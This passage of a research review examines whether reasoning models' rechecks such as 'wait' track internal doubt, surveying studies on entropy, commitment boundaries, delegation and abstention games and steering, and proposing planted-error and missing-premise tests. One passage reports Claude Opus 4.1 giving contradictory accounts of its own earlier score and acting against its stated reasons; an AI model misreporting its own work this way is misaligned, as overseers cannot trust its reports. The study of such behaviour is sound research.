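In the third model, which was trained to imitate R1's traces, the correlation with stopping was zero. One possible explanation is that copying text passes on the words of doubt more easily than the signals behind them. The contrast with the other two models is only partial, though, because in all three, low internal confidence went with a higher probability that the next word would be "wait" or similar.

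Some of that link comes from how the researchers chose the direction. They picked the version that most changed the probability of such words when added to the activations, a technique called steering. They point out that steering a model along a direction doesn't show that the model relies on it as much when it isn't steered. The correlations also mix proposals from many questions.

A cruder sign of doubt is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 50,456 pairs of consecutive steps from an 8-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths. Entropy averaged 0.734 in steps just before a recheck and 0.599 in steps before ordinary reasoning. If the values follow bell curves, a random step from before a recheck would have higher entropy than a random step from before ordinary reasoning about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean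 no relation. Harder questions could again raise both entropy and rechecking. Cheng and colleagues found no significant relationship between the entropy of a proposal and whether the model stopped there.

Entropy also measures doubt about wording, which need not be doubt about the answer. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that "wait", "check" and "hold" are frequent among the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy. This shows that the model could easily have written something else at those points, but that would also be true if it wrote "wait" at random.

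Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, examined the activations just before "wait" in the same 8-billion-parameter model that Yan and colleagues used, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces. They broke the activations down into 32,768 features, which are recurring patterns that a second network learns to pick out, and estimated how much each feature raised or lowered the probability of "wait". They then strengthened or reversed the 50 features that raised it most and the 50 that lowered it most, one at a time, while the model tried to find three primes that add up to 100. Depending on the feature, the model went back to the beginning, recalled unrelated facts, repeated "I don't know", wrapped up, or just wrote "wait" over and over.

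A model's internal state just before it writes "wait" influences both that word and the kind of reasoning that follows. But activations determine the probability of every word a model writes, including words it writes from habit. Some features were therefore bound to promote "wait", and finding them isn't evidence of doubt. Comparing how active those features are after a mistake and after correct work on the same problem would be more informative.

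### Rechecks after the answer has settled

If low confidence triggers rechecks, they should become rarer once the model is sure of its answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, located that point in traces from gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 4 26B. They forced an answer after every sentence and found the sentence with the largest rise in confidence, which they call the commitment boundary:

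i* = the sentence i with the largest pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

Here pᵢ is the model's confidence after sentence i. Confidence usually rises abruptly. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its trace, depending on the problem set, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

Scalena and colleagues then counted sentences that had a word such as "wait", "but", "check" or "let's" among their first three words. These sentences made up a similar share of the text before and after the boundary, with no consistent difference across the three models. Some of these words have other uses, and before the boundary the model often has no answer to check yet. Even so, confidence in the answer changed greatly at the boundary while hesitant language hardly changed. Doubt about the final answer is therefore unlikely to be the main trigger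 for these words, though doubt about a single step could be.

They went further and argued that what follows the boundary has little or no influence on the answer. As a test, they altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on the 2025 AIME by adding or subtracting up to 5, and forced an answer again. These are the shares of runs that kept the original answer:

| Numbers altered | Altered before the boundary | Altered after the boundary |
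|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The two columns come from different set-ups. To test the text before the boundary, the researchers cut the trace at the boundary, so the model had only the damaged text to work from. To test the text after it, they kept the whole trace, including the undamaged derivation, so the answer survived more often, as expected. A fairer comparison would damage the first part and leave the rest in place, where later restatements and checks might restore the answer. The later text also affected the answer, since altering half of its numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs.

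A more basic problem is that the boundary can only be found in hindsight. Suppose a model reaches a confident answer in each of 100 traces and then rechecks once. Ten of the answers are wrong, and the recheck fixes three of them. In those three traces, the largest rise in the probability of the final answer comes when the model reaches the corrected answer, so the recheck falls before the boundary. In the other 97, the recheck falls after the boundary and changes nothing. Someone who looked only at the text after the boundary would find 97 rechecks and no corrections, although rechecking had raised accuracy from 90% to 93%.

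The model can't determine in advance which kind of trace it is in, so a check that confirms an answer may still have been worth making. Scalena and colleagues caution against calling the later text useless and suggest it might help calibrate the model's confidence or serve a purpose in training.

Some checks seem to have almost no effect on a model's answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) gives an example from Nemotron3-Nano in which altering a verification step changed the model's confidence in its answer by less than one part in a hundred billion. But one example doesn't establish how common such checks are or what made the model write this one.

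### Two kinds of "wait"

In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) sorted uses of "wait" by whether they came before or after a similar jump, this time in the probability of the correct answer. They call a "wait" before the jump "rethinking" and one after it "recalling", as in "Wait, but let me double-check". They compared two models built on the same base, one that DeepSeek trained on about 800,000 examples and another, s1.1-32B, trained on about 1,000 R1 traces.

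The two models wrote similar numbers of recalling "waits". Before the jump, s1.1-32B wrote about one and a half times as many rethinking "waits" as the DeepSeek model. But a rethinking "wait" in the DeepSeek model was about four times as likely to be followed within 384 tokens by a rise of more than 80 percentage points in the probability of the correct answer.

A thousand examples therefore seem to be enough to train a model to double-check a finished answer, but not to write "wait" where reconsidering helps. This supports the idea that some rechecks are copied habits while others depend on something harder to learn. However, the DeepSeek model may just be better at solving problems, in which case the probability would also rise more often after paragraphs that begin with "so" or "now". Hwang and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational, and the jump that separates their two kinds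 of "wait" is, like the commitment boundary, visible only afterwards.

In the same study, the DeepSeek model gave "wait" an average probability of 25.8% at the start of a paragraph in traces that ended wrong and 15.4% in traces that ended right. This difference would fit a model that responds to its errors, but the two groups of traces answer different questions and were classed as right or wrong only by their final answers.

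### Changing an answer without words

A model can also revise an answer without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studies Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token. Because its developers trained it with varying numbers of passes, researchers can read a proper answer after each pass. When asked what starfish are classified as, the model first leaned towards "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm".

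Cui and Ye gave the model 260 four-option questions with the options in 25 different orders, and ran 30 passes each time. They counted a reversal when one option led for at least three passes in a row and another later took the lead and kept it. This happened in 32% of runs. In 72% of reversals, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. They compare this with a chance rate of 25%, but their breakdown includes only the three wrong options, so a third is a fairer baseline. The new answer was right in 52% of reversals.

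The researchers conclude that the model can be wrong, notice and recover. Their results show that it was wrong and recovered, but not that it noticed. The leading option may change because further computation favours another one, with no separate signal that the first was wrong. The model didn't decide to keep going either, since the experimenters had fixed the number of passes. The study does show that correction doesn't require a written recheck. If ordinary reasoning models can do something similar between one word and the next, a trace without "wait" may hide a correction, and counting written rechecks will underestimate how often models respond to their mistakes.

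### How tight is the link?

The studies measure doubt in different ways, but they can be compared by whether they hold the question fixed:

| Sign of doubt | Link to rechecking | Question held fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe below 90% at some point (Boppana and colleagues) | About twice as many turns per step | No |
| Entropy of the step before (Yan and colleagues) | Higher before a recheck about 61% of the time | No |
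| Low internal confidence in a stated answer (Cheng and colleagues) | Correlation between confidence and stopping of 0.49, 0.64 and 0.00 in three models | No |
| Low stated confidence in an answer (Cheng and colleagues) | Correlation between confidence and stopping of 0.22 | Yes, within a trace |
| Answer not yet settled (Scalena and colleagues) | Hesitation words about equally common before and after | Yes, within a trace |

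The two comparisons within a trace show little or no link, which suggests that differences between questions account for part of the link in the other comparisons. However, stated confidence is a poor measure, and the internal measure might work better within a trace, as it did across traces. For now, the link between internal signals and rechecks looks weak in general, but moderately strong in two models just after they state an answer.

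Every row also concerns the model's confidence and not its accuracy, so even a tight link would not show that rechecks follow errors.

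## Do language models pass skip and delegate tests adapted from animals?

Studies of finished traces depend on when a model happens to recheck. Animal researchers instead offered a choice on every trial, and several groups have now done the same with language models, letting them skip a question, hand it to a teammate or pay for help. If a model can't act on its uncertainty when a prompt offers such a choice, it probably isn't doing so unprompted in the middle of a trace, unless training has taught it to recheck but not to skip.

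### The Delegate Game

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested 17 models on a two-player game. The model first answers several hundred questions alone. Ackerman records which answers are right and, where the developer provides token probabilities, the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options. In a new session, the prompt shows 50 other questions with the model's answers, which aren't marked right or wrong. It also shows whether an invented teammate got each question right. The model then answers more questions or delegates them to the teammate, aiming to get the team as many right answers as possible.

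The model never has to state its confidence, but it does better if it can estimate how likely it is to be right. With a teammate who is right 60% of the time, it should answer only when its own chance of being right is above 60%.

A model could also delegate whatever looks hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for the question's subject, its length, its share of non-alphabetic characters and, for the science questions, human ratings of difficulty. Models with token probabilities also estimated how many college-educated people would get each question right. The result is a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things go together once a third is held fixed. With a single cue, it is

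r = (r_AC − r_AD × r_CD) / √[(1 − r_AD²)(1 − r_CD²)]

where A is choosing to answer, C is having been right earlier and D is how easy the question looks. If A and C correlate at 0.40, and each correlates with D at 0.50, the partial correlation is 0.20. Half of the apparent self-knowledge was a response to easy-looking questions.

The questions covered graduate-level science and obscure facts, in multiple-choice and short-answer versions. Many models had partial correlations clearly above zero, and newer models tended to do better, but the highest was only 0.3. If a model is right half the time and answers half the questions, a correlation of 0.3 means it answers 65% of the questions it would get right and 35% of those it would get wrong.

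The low figure has several possible causes besides poor monitoring. Some models, especially OpenAI's, tended not to delegate, which reflects their criterion for answering rather than their sensitivity to being wrong. If a model is right on 40% of questions but answers 80%, the correlation between answering and being right can't exceed 0.41, however well the model monitors its accuracy. The models' confidence, measured by token probabilities, was also a weak predictor of accuracy, with an area under the curve of only 0.5 to 0.75.

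Entropy is a fairer measure of whether a model uses the signal it has, because a model can use a signal that is inaccurate. The strongest partial correlation with entropy was nearly 0.5. But surface cues often predicted delegation just as well as entropy or correctness did, and nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted it did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models were more likely to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on them.

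If a model delegated at random, the team's accuracy would fall between the two players' own accuracies. The team can beat the better player only if the model delegates the right questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did, by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones.

Some models explained their choices when the prompt allowed it. Claude Opus 4.1 gave its earlier score as 11 out of 50 in one explanation and 32 out of 50 in another, and some of its decisions contradicted its stated reasons. These inconsistencies support the decision to measure how models act on their doubt instead of what they write about it.

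### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can work out which answer it would give. The model sees a question it has answered before, with its old answer hidden. The prompt states, truthfully or not, that the answer was wrong and asks for a different one. A model that can work out what it would have answered should avoid that answer.

Models also change answers for no good reason, so Ackerman ran a neutral version with the message "Your response was lost in transmission. Choose again." The score is the increase in the share of changed answers from the neutral version to the game, divided by the largest possible increase. A model that changes 10% of its answers in the neutral version and 40% in the game scores 0.30/0.90, or 0.33.

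Many models scored above zero, but a model could do so without knowing its old answer. Ackerman tested three such strategies on the multiple-choice questions, using the models with token probabilities:

| Strategy | Evidence against it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | Above-chance accuracy on questions the model first got wrong | Ruled out for every model that changed more answers |
| Choose an implausible option | Changed answers usually go to the original second choice | Not ruled out for DeepSeek's model or two Gemini models in reasoning mode |
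| Add random noise | Entropy no higher than before | Ruled out for four models |

GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every test on both sets of questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with reasoning switched off, passed on the science questions only. Higher entropy doesn't prove that the other models added noise, since the unusual prompt may have confused them.

Even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. A model might also change its answer in a way the three strategies don't cover, by reasoning that the wrong answer was probably the most tempting one and choosing the runner-up. Any reader could do that without special access to the model. A useful control would be to tell the model that *another* model had answered wrongly. If the model is using knowledge of itself, it should then change its answer less often.

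### Abstention and steering

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, went beyond correlations by changing a model's internal state. Their experiment had four phases:

1. The model answered 1,000 four-option questions about obscure facts and could not skip any. The researchers recorded the probability of its chosen answer, adjusted to match accuracy on separate questions. They also showed the model its answer and asked how likely it was to be right.
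2. The same questions came with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, though all of them did.
3. The researchers repeated the second phase on 500 questions while steering the model's activations.
4. The prompt told the model to abstain when its confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%.

In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions. Its confidence in the first phase predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty, its wording or how easy it was to find relevant text on Wikipedia. A rise of 0.1 in confidence made abstention about 12 percentage points less likely. Yet abstaining raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 63.7%, when it had to answer every question, to 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer. With perfect monitoring, a model that abstained this often could have answered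 all the remaining questions correctly.

Kumaran and colleagues steered Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering. Steering it towards low confidence raised abstention to 66.5%, and steering it towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

Steering had a very large effect on how often Gemma answered, but the questions it skipped were not much riskier than those it attempted. It answered 33.5% of questions under the strongest low-confidence steering and got 59.2% of them right. It answered 93% under the strongest high-confidence steering and got 53.7% right. If steering changed only which questions Gemma answered, it got about 51% of the extra questions right.

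### Confidence or competing answers?

The steering may have worked without changing any judgement of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found the direction by comparing 25 trials with a high margin to 25 with a low one, where

margin = probability of the best answer − probability of abstaining

A low margin means that abstaining nearly won, so the direction points from states where the model is close to abstaining to states where it is not. Adding this direction could simply strengthen the answers and weaken the abstain option, which would be another form of response competition.

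The researchers tried to separate the two stages statistically. They attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. But Gemma always gave its most probable response, so it abstained whenever abstaining was more probable than every answer. The "shift of confidence" is a change in the difference between these same probabilities, so it would explain most of the effect whatever the steering did inside the model.

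Other results from the same study are harder to explain by competition alone. In all four models, the confidence stated in the first phase helped predict abstention even after accounting for the probability of the chosen answer. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, so stated confidence added information beyond the strength of the leading answer. GPT-4o also abstained more as the instructed threshold rose. To explain this by competition, we would have to assume that the instruction itself strengthens the abstain option, which is possible but makes the explanation less simple.

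Ackerman controls for this more directly with a version of the Delegate Game in which the model first outputs only whether it will answer or delegate, then gives its answer later if it chose to. The possible answers therefore don't compete with delegation for the same token. Hampton's monkeys similarly accepted or declined a test before its pictures appeared. In the models Ackerman selected for this version, decisions generally still followed entropy, but less closely. Competition may therefore explain part of the original result, though the unusual instructions may also have confused the models.

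So some models have a usable confidence signal, and steering can change the behaviour that depends on it. But these experiments don't show that the signal detects errors well. In Gemma, a probe on the steered activations separated right answers from wrong ones with an area under the curve of only 0.59.

### Bets and paid hints

You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, made models pay for help. A right answer earned one point, whether it came from the model or from an expert. Asking the expert cost a fixed fee plus a charge for waiting, so it was worthwhile when

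own chance of being right < expert's accuracy − fee − waiting charge

If the expert is right 80% of the time and asking deducts a total of 0.1 points, a model should ask when its own chance of being right is below 70%.

All seven models in the main experiment asked more often when they were less confident, but they mostly failed to account for the expected payoff from asking. When help was free, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased asking by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from −4 to +6. With a waiting charge of 1.5 points, even a right answer from the expert left the model with −0.5 points, less than the zero it would get for answering wrongly itself. The models still asked on 21% to 94% of questions.

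These are failures of control more than of monitoring. The models chose in a single token with their reasoning mode switched off, so they had little opportunity to work out the expected scores. In a purely numerical version, they chose the better action on 59% to 69% of trials when they had to calculate the scores, and on 83% to nearly 100% when the prompt supplied them.

The confidence signal didn't always help much either. In a trivia version by You and colleagues, a program decided when to use the expert. It did just as well using each model's average accuracy as using the model's stated confidence in each answer.

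*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) had 20 models answer questions, then keep or withdraw each answer and bet on whether it was right. The main measure is the withdrawal rate for wrong answers minus the rate for right ones, which is a hit rate minus a false-alarm rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest difference, at 39 percentage points, and seven other models had differences of at least 15. The questions varied in difficulty, so public cues could account for some of these differences.

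In a separate task, models could answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit or decline for a quarter. Sonnet answered directly 98.6% of the time, which Cacioli interprets as monitoring without regulation. However, a hint earns at most half a point, so a model should take one only if its chance of answering correctly without it is below 50%. Sonnet's average score was 0.91, so it may have had little reason to take hints.

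In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) found overconfident wagers in all 16 models tested, including DeepSeek-R1. In longer tasks, the models attempted and failed 60% of the parts in their weak subjects. Showing them their own past scores didn't significantly help, but a program that controlled when they could proceed reduced the figure to 14%. That reduction is less impressive than it sounds, because delegated parts don't count as failures, so a program that delegated everything would reduce the figure to zero.

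### What changes when the model reasons first

Most of these results come from models that answered immediately. Ackerman tested two Gemini models in reasoning mode, and they seemed to do worse on the entropy measure. But the entropy of their answers was very low and varied little, which made a correlation hard to detect. If a trace ends with "so the answer is B", the model will give B a probability near 100% whether or not B is right. The doubt may have been present earlier in the trace and disappeared from the final probabilities once the trace reached a conclusion.

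A researcher can recover some of that variation by generating many traces for each question. If 12 of 20 traces end in B and 8 in C, the model is much less certain than the last token of any one trace suggests. But this measures uncertainty about the question, not doubt at a particular step.

Cacioli tested related models with and without long reasoning. The ordinary version of Alibaba's Qwen 80B had a withdrawal difference of 29.5 percentage points, while the reasoning version kept nearly every answer and had a difference of 1.5. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers, although it scored 100% on four of the five tasks. Each model took the test only once, and R1's perfect scores include trick questions on which 17 of the 20 models got nothing right, so the results should be checked for a recording error. If the results are sound, both reasoning models had extreme criteria, and they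 made so few errors that their sensitivity is hard to judge.

In their survey, Liu and colleagues also cite studies in which long reasoning made self-assessment worse, and in which reasoning models predicted their own success no better than other models did.

In the most relevant replication, *Nudgeability* (Saxena and Upadhyay, 2026) tested nine open-weight reasoning models on two sets of problems that require combining several facts. After reasoning, a model could answer or call a search tool. In 17 of 18 comparisons, models called the tool more often on problems they had failed without it, but the median difference was only 5.6 percentage points. The comparisons don't control for problem difficulty, so public cues could explain even this small difference.

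Saxena and Upadhyay then inserted one sentence at the end of each trace and let the model continue. Replacing "I feel confident in my answer" with "I do not feel confident in my answer" raised tool use by a median of 20.6 percentage points. In two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, tool use rose by 53 to 70 points. But only 42% of the changed decisions suited the model's actual ability on the problem, about 2 points more than if the same number of changes had been made on randomly chosen problems.

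This creates a problem for using delegation to test reasoning models, because a written doubt can make a model delegate whether or not the doubt is justified. If a model writes "I'm not sure" from habit and then calls a tool, the call will seem to confirm the doubt, although the model may only be responding to the text.

### From a forced choice to a recheck

A skip test also requires less of a model than spontaneous rechecking does. The prompt states that the model can skip, explains when to do so and requires a decision about a whole question. To recheck for the right reason, a model has to respond to doubt about one step without being told when to check. A model that has a signal it can use to decide whether to skip doesn't necessarily use that signal to decide when to recheck. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether confidence triggers backtracking in reasoning models.

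The reverse inference is also unsafe, because a reasoning model could delegate badly and still recheck in the right places. Training with outcome reward gives a model a lot of practice at deciding whether to continue a solution, but perhaps none at handing questions to an invented teammate.

One could test how delegating relates to rechecking by pausing a reasoning trace at many points and offering the model the option to hand over the problem. These choices could then be compared with how likely the model is to recheck when it continues undisturbed from the same points. If it tends to hand over where its work is wrong but is no more likely to recheck there, it has a usable error signal that doesn't guide its rechecking.

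## Which tests need only the model's text?

An experimenter can pause a trace and offer a handover without access to the model's weights, just by changing some text and reading what the model writes next. The six tests proposed below work this way. Each borrows a control from the animal experiments, and several have partial precedents.

Some designs require the experimenter to write the beginning of the model's trace. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that leading closed models don't allow this. These designs therefore suit open-weight models, which experimenters can run themselves or rent from a hosting company. Designs that change only the question or the instructions also work on closed models if the company shows the full trace.

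### Planted errors

Basile and colleagues deliberately impaired monkeys' memories, and the monkeys asked to see the answer more often. An experimenter can do the equivalent to a model by putting an error into its trace. Suppose a correct partial solution contains the line "17 × 24 = 408". The experimenter makes two edited copies, one with "24 × 17 = 408" and one with "24 × 17 = 418". The edits disturb the text about equally, but only the second makes it false. The experimenter cuts all three versions after this line and lets the model continue from each.

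The measure is how often a recheck begins within the next two sentences. Suppose the model normally rechecks at 25% of such points, and that whatever it responds to raises this to 35%:

| Explanation | Unedited line | Harmless edit | Planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Response to text that looks out of place | 25% | 35% | 35% |
| Response to the error | 25% | 25% | 35% |

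Kou and colleagues compared planted errors with unedited text, but that comparison can't separate the last two rows. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) has the same limitation because it compares traces that start with an unhelpful thought to traces with nothing inserted.

The last row doesn't separate proofreading from self-monitoring, because any reader could find the planted error. A positive result would rule out pure habit but wouldn't establish a private signal. A negative result wouldn't rule out such a signal, because a model's own mistakes may come with internal signs of uncertainty that a planted mistake lacks.

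Adding the model's natural errors would help. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) describes a good way to find them. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 read each trace alongside a worked solution and marked the earliest error, and the researchers kept only errors that both models marked. They then cut the trace once before the error and once after it. The second cut always leaves a longer text, so a better control is an error-free attempt at the same problem, cut at the same step, as in Theron's study.

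### How many prefixes?

The number of prefixes needed in each arm to detect a difference between 35% and 25% is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.35 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.35 − 0.25)² ≈ 325

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, so the experiment would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. The most important comparison is between the harmless edit and the planted error, and those two arms need 325 continuations each. An unedited arm of the same size brings the total to 975.

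Suppose the model rechecks after 114 of the 325 errors and 81 of the 325 harmless edits. The difference is about 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 17. These rates give a d′ of about 0.29, far below the 1.29 that Kou and colleagues measured in OLMo-3 after reinforcement learning. Detecting a difference as large as theirs would take only about 13 prefixes per arm. The sample of 325 per arm is meant for subtler errors, which are closer to the ones strong models make.

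The formula holds only if the prefixes are independent, and prefixes from the same question aren't. With m prefixes per question and a correlation of ρ between them, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Five prefixes per question and a correlation of 0.2 give a factor of 1.8, or about 585 prefixes per arm. Using every prefix in all three arms cancels many of the differences between questions and can reduce this number. But errors are easier to spot in some questions than in others, so planning for the larger number would be safer. Sampling more continuations from each prefix makes the estimate of its recheck rate more precise, but isn't a substitute for more questions.

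### Scoring the continuations

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran the closest existing experiment. They changed one step in a correct solution, cut the text there and let the model continue. On grade-school maths, Google's Gemma 2 9B reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 94.5% of cases. It explicitly corrected the error in 1.6% and followed it to a wrong answer in 3.9%. Counting only written rechecks would miss nearly all of this model's recoveries.

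A silent recovery might mean that the model detected the error, or that it ignored the trace and solved the problem from the question. To tell these apart, *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* includes a variant that hides the question while the model writes its final answer, so a model that ignored the damaged trace would have nothing to work from.

The scoring rules also need care. Jia and Mu had a language model label the same continuations under four differently worded sets of instructions. Of the continuations that avoided a wrong answer, it labelled between 4.0% and 89.2% as silent recoveries, depending on the instructions. Two people following explicit definitions agreed on 97.4% of a sample of 500, so the distinction is clear enough. Searching for words such as "wait" worked badly, partly because some of the planted text already contained them.

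*CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) has useful rules for counting "backtracking". It counts an admitted error, a deliberate restart or a change of strategy, but not a "however" without an admitted mistake. A test of rechecks should use a broader definition, since a check that confirms the work is still a recheck. Scorers shouldn't know which arm of the test each continuation came from.

The distance between the error and the recheck is also worth recording. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) analyses a mathematical model of repeated attempts at a problem. The number of attempts needed grows only polynomially with solution length if rechecks reliably find the earliest wrong step, but repeated attempts have no such advantage over starting afresh each time if rechecks find only late errors.

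They also planted single errors in arithmetic chains and equations and asked a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to name the first wrong step. It named the exact step in a fair share of cases and a later step in a few. But the traces were synthetic and the prompt told the model to look for an error, so the result doesn't show that a model would recheck its own trace unprompted.

### Does an edited trace read as foreign?

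A model could recheck a planted error just because it would never have written that error itself. Napa and colleagues tested whether four large open reasoning models could detect changes to their traces. Without a warning that someone might have edited the trace, the models performed at chance. With a warning, they usually did only slightly better, even when the researchers had replaced the whole trace with another model's. They detected changes to other models' traces about as well as changes to their own.

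When told that their trace contained an inserted step unrelated to the problem, the models found it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, compared with less than 10% for a deleted or paraphrased step. Planted errors should therefore stay on topic and keep the original wording. One edit in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), for example, kept the text consistent by replacing a number everywhere it occurred, while another deleted the last quarter of a solution and left a visible gap before the answer.

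These results make it less likely that foreignness would ruin the test, but they don't rule it out. A model might write "wait" after an odd line without being able to report that someone had edited it, and the harmless edit controls for this.

### The same error in someone else's turn

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors in two places, the model's own unfinished answer and the user's message. The measure is

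blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's turn / accuracy after the same error in the user's turn)

Fourteen models without special reasoning training recovered from errors in their own turn only about a third as often as from the same errors in the user's turn, an average blind spot of 64.5%. Reasoning models generally had small or negative blind spots. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces solved 92% of grade-school problems after an error in its own turn and 89% after the same error in the user's. But another model trained on them, with 8 billion parameters, had a blind spot of 49% on trivial questions.

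The 64.5% is weak evidence against private signals. A model with such signals might be expected to do better on its own errors, but the experimenter wrote most of the errors in both versions. Tsui limits the conclusion to the effect of conversational role for a related reason. The versions also differ because, after an error in the user's message, the model starts a new answer and can solve the problem from the beginning without detecting any mistake.

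*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) also found that an instruction could redirect a model's reasoning when it arrived in a new turn, even though it didn't reliably do so when inserted into the trace. A planted-error test should therefore keep the error in the model's own trace in every arm.

Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in the user's turn, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. So models can correct at least some of the errors they miss, though a fresh start may explain part of this result too.

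### A missing premise

An experimenter can give a model an equivalent of Hampton's no-sample trials by removing a necessary premise from a problem without telling the model. As a control, the experimenter removes a sentence of about the same length that the solution doesn't need. The experimenter then measures how many times the model rechecks per thousand tokens and where in the trace it does so.

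If rechecking is habitual, the model should recheck at the same rate in both versions. If it is responding to awkward wording, either deletion should raise the rate. If it is monitoring its own reasoning, the rate should rise only when the necessary premise is missing, and mainly from the point where the solution requires that premise.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed one number from each of 582 grade-school problems. R1 then wrote "wait" 14.4 times per response, compared with 3.5 for the complete problems. But its responses grew from 1,226 to 3,246 tokens, so the rate per thousand tokens rose only from 2.9 to 4.4. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces, the rate rose from 0.8 to 8.6, far more than length can explain. Both comparisons were with complete problems, so it is unclear how much the rate would have changed if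 the deletion had left the problems solvable.

Refusals would be a poor measure in this design. In 95.5% of its responses, R1 wrote that the problem might be unsolvable, typically around the second step, yet it declined to answer only 16.5% of the problems. Training on such problems narrows this gap but doesn't close it. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a Qwen3 model for abstaining. Afterwards, it recognised the missing information in 77.8% of cases but abstained in only 63.6%.

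The design can fail if the model has seen the original problem in training and fills in the number from memory, so the problems should be new. It also has the same weakness as Hampton's trials, since any careful reader can notice a missing premise, just as any observer can notice a missing picture.

A version that depends on what the model knows would be more informative. The problem could leave out a fact the model might not have learned, such as the density of a particular liquid. The experimenter would ask about such facts directly in a separate session to establish which ones the model knows, then compare known and unknown facts that look equally obscure to an outside reader. If the model rechecks more when it has to use an unknown value, the difference comes from its own knowledge, which isn't visible in the question. The model may still write a hesitant "I think it's about 0.8" before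 rechecking, so the analysis should treat such phrases as public cues.

### A new symbol for passing

*Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals* reported that monkeys continued to skip hard trials when experimenters gave them new tasks. The equivalent for a model is a new response, such as the symbol ◊, which hardly appears in its training text, whereas "Wait" is common there. The prompt could explain that ◊ skips the problem for partial credit, or exchanges some credit for a hint, and that a second symbol means "continue".

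The experimenter pauses traces at many points, as with the handover, and compares the model's choices with how it continues from those points when undisturbed. The experimenter also swaps the symbols' meanings at random to control for any preference for particular symbols.

If rechecks are only a verbal habit, they should be unrelated to passes. If the model responds to public cues, rechecks and passes may occur in the same states, but the link should disappear among states that an outside reader considers equally risky. If the model monitors itself, the link should remain among those states, and both rechecks and passes should be more common where the work is wrong.

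Estimating the chance of a recheck requires many continuations. If the true chance is 30%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points with 20 continuations and just under 5 with 100. This noise makes a real link look weaker than it is.

A more serious problem is that a written doubt may prompt a recheck, as it prompted tool calls in Saxena and Upadhyay's study. The experimenter should therefore pause traces before a recheck begins and exclude points that come soon after an expression of doubt.

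A model might also fail to use the symbol because it has had no practice. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* notes that animals typically need many hundreds of trials before they use an opt-out response strategically. An experimenter who can't train the model has to put the practice in the prompt, as a series of solved examples with a score at the end. If passes are unrelated to rechecks, the experimenter should first check whether the model passes sensibly on whole questions that it can't answer.

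### The price of checking

Zakrzewski, Perdue and colleagues write in *Cashing out* that most animal tests keep the risks and rewards fixed, which may encourage inflexible responses. When some experimenters varied the effort required instead, apes mainly gave up unnecessary looks into tubes.

A prompt could similarly deduct 0, 2 or 10 points for each recheck, where a right answer earns 100. If a recheck repairs 30% of wrong answers and spoils 1% of right ones, it is worth making when the chance of error is above about 3%, 10% or 35%, respectively. The experimenter should use the same prefixes with every deduction, so that the work is equally right or wrong each time. As a control, other prompts would deduct the same amounts for something irrelevant, such as using a bulleted list, in case any mention of deductions makes the model write less.

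Suppose a model's rechecks have a d′ of 1. Raising the price should move its criterion but leave its sensitivity about the same:

| Model | Wrong states, free | Right states, free | Wrong states, expensive | Right states, expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rechecks follow errors | 84% | 50% | 50% | 16% |
| Rechecks are habitual | 50% | 50% | 16% | 16% |

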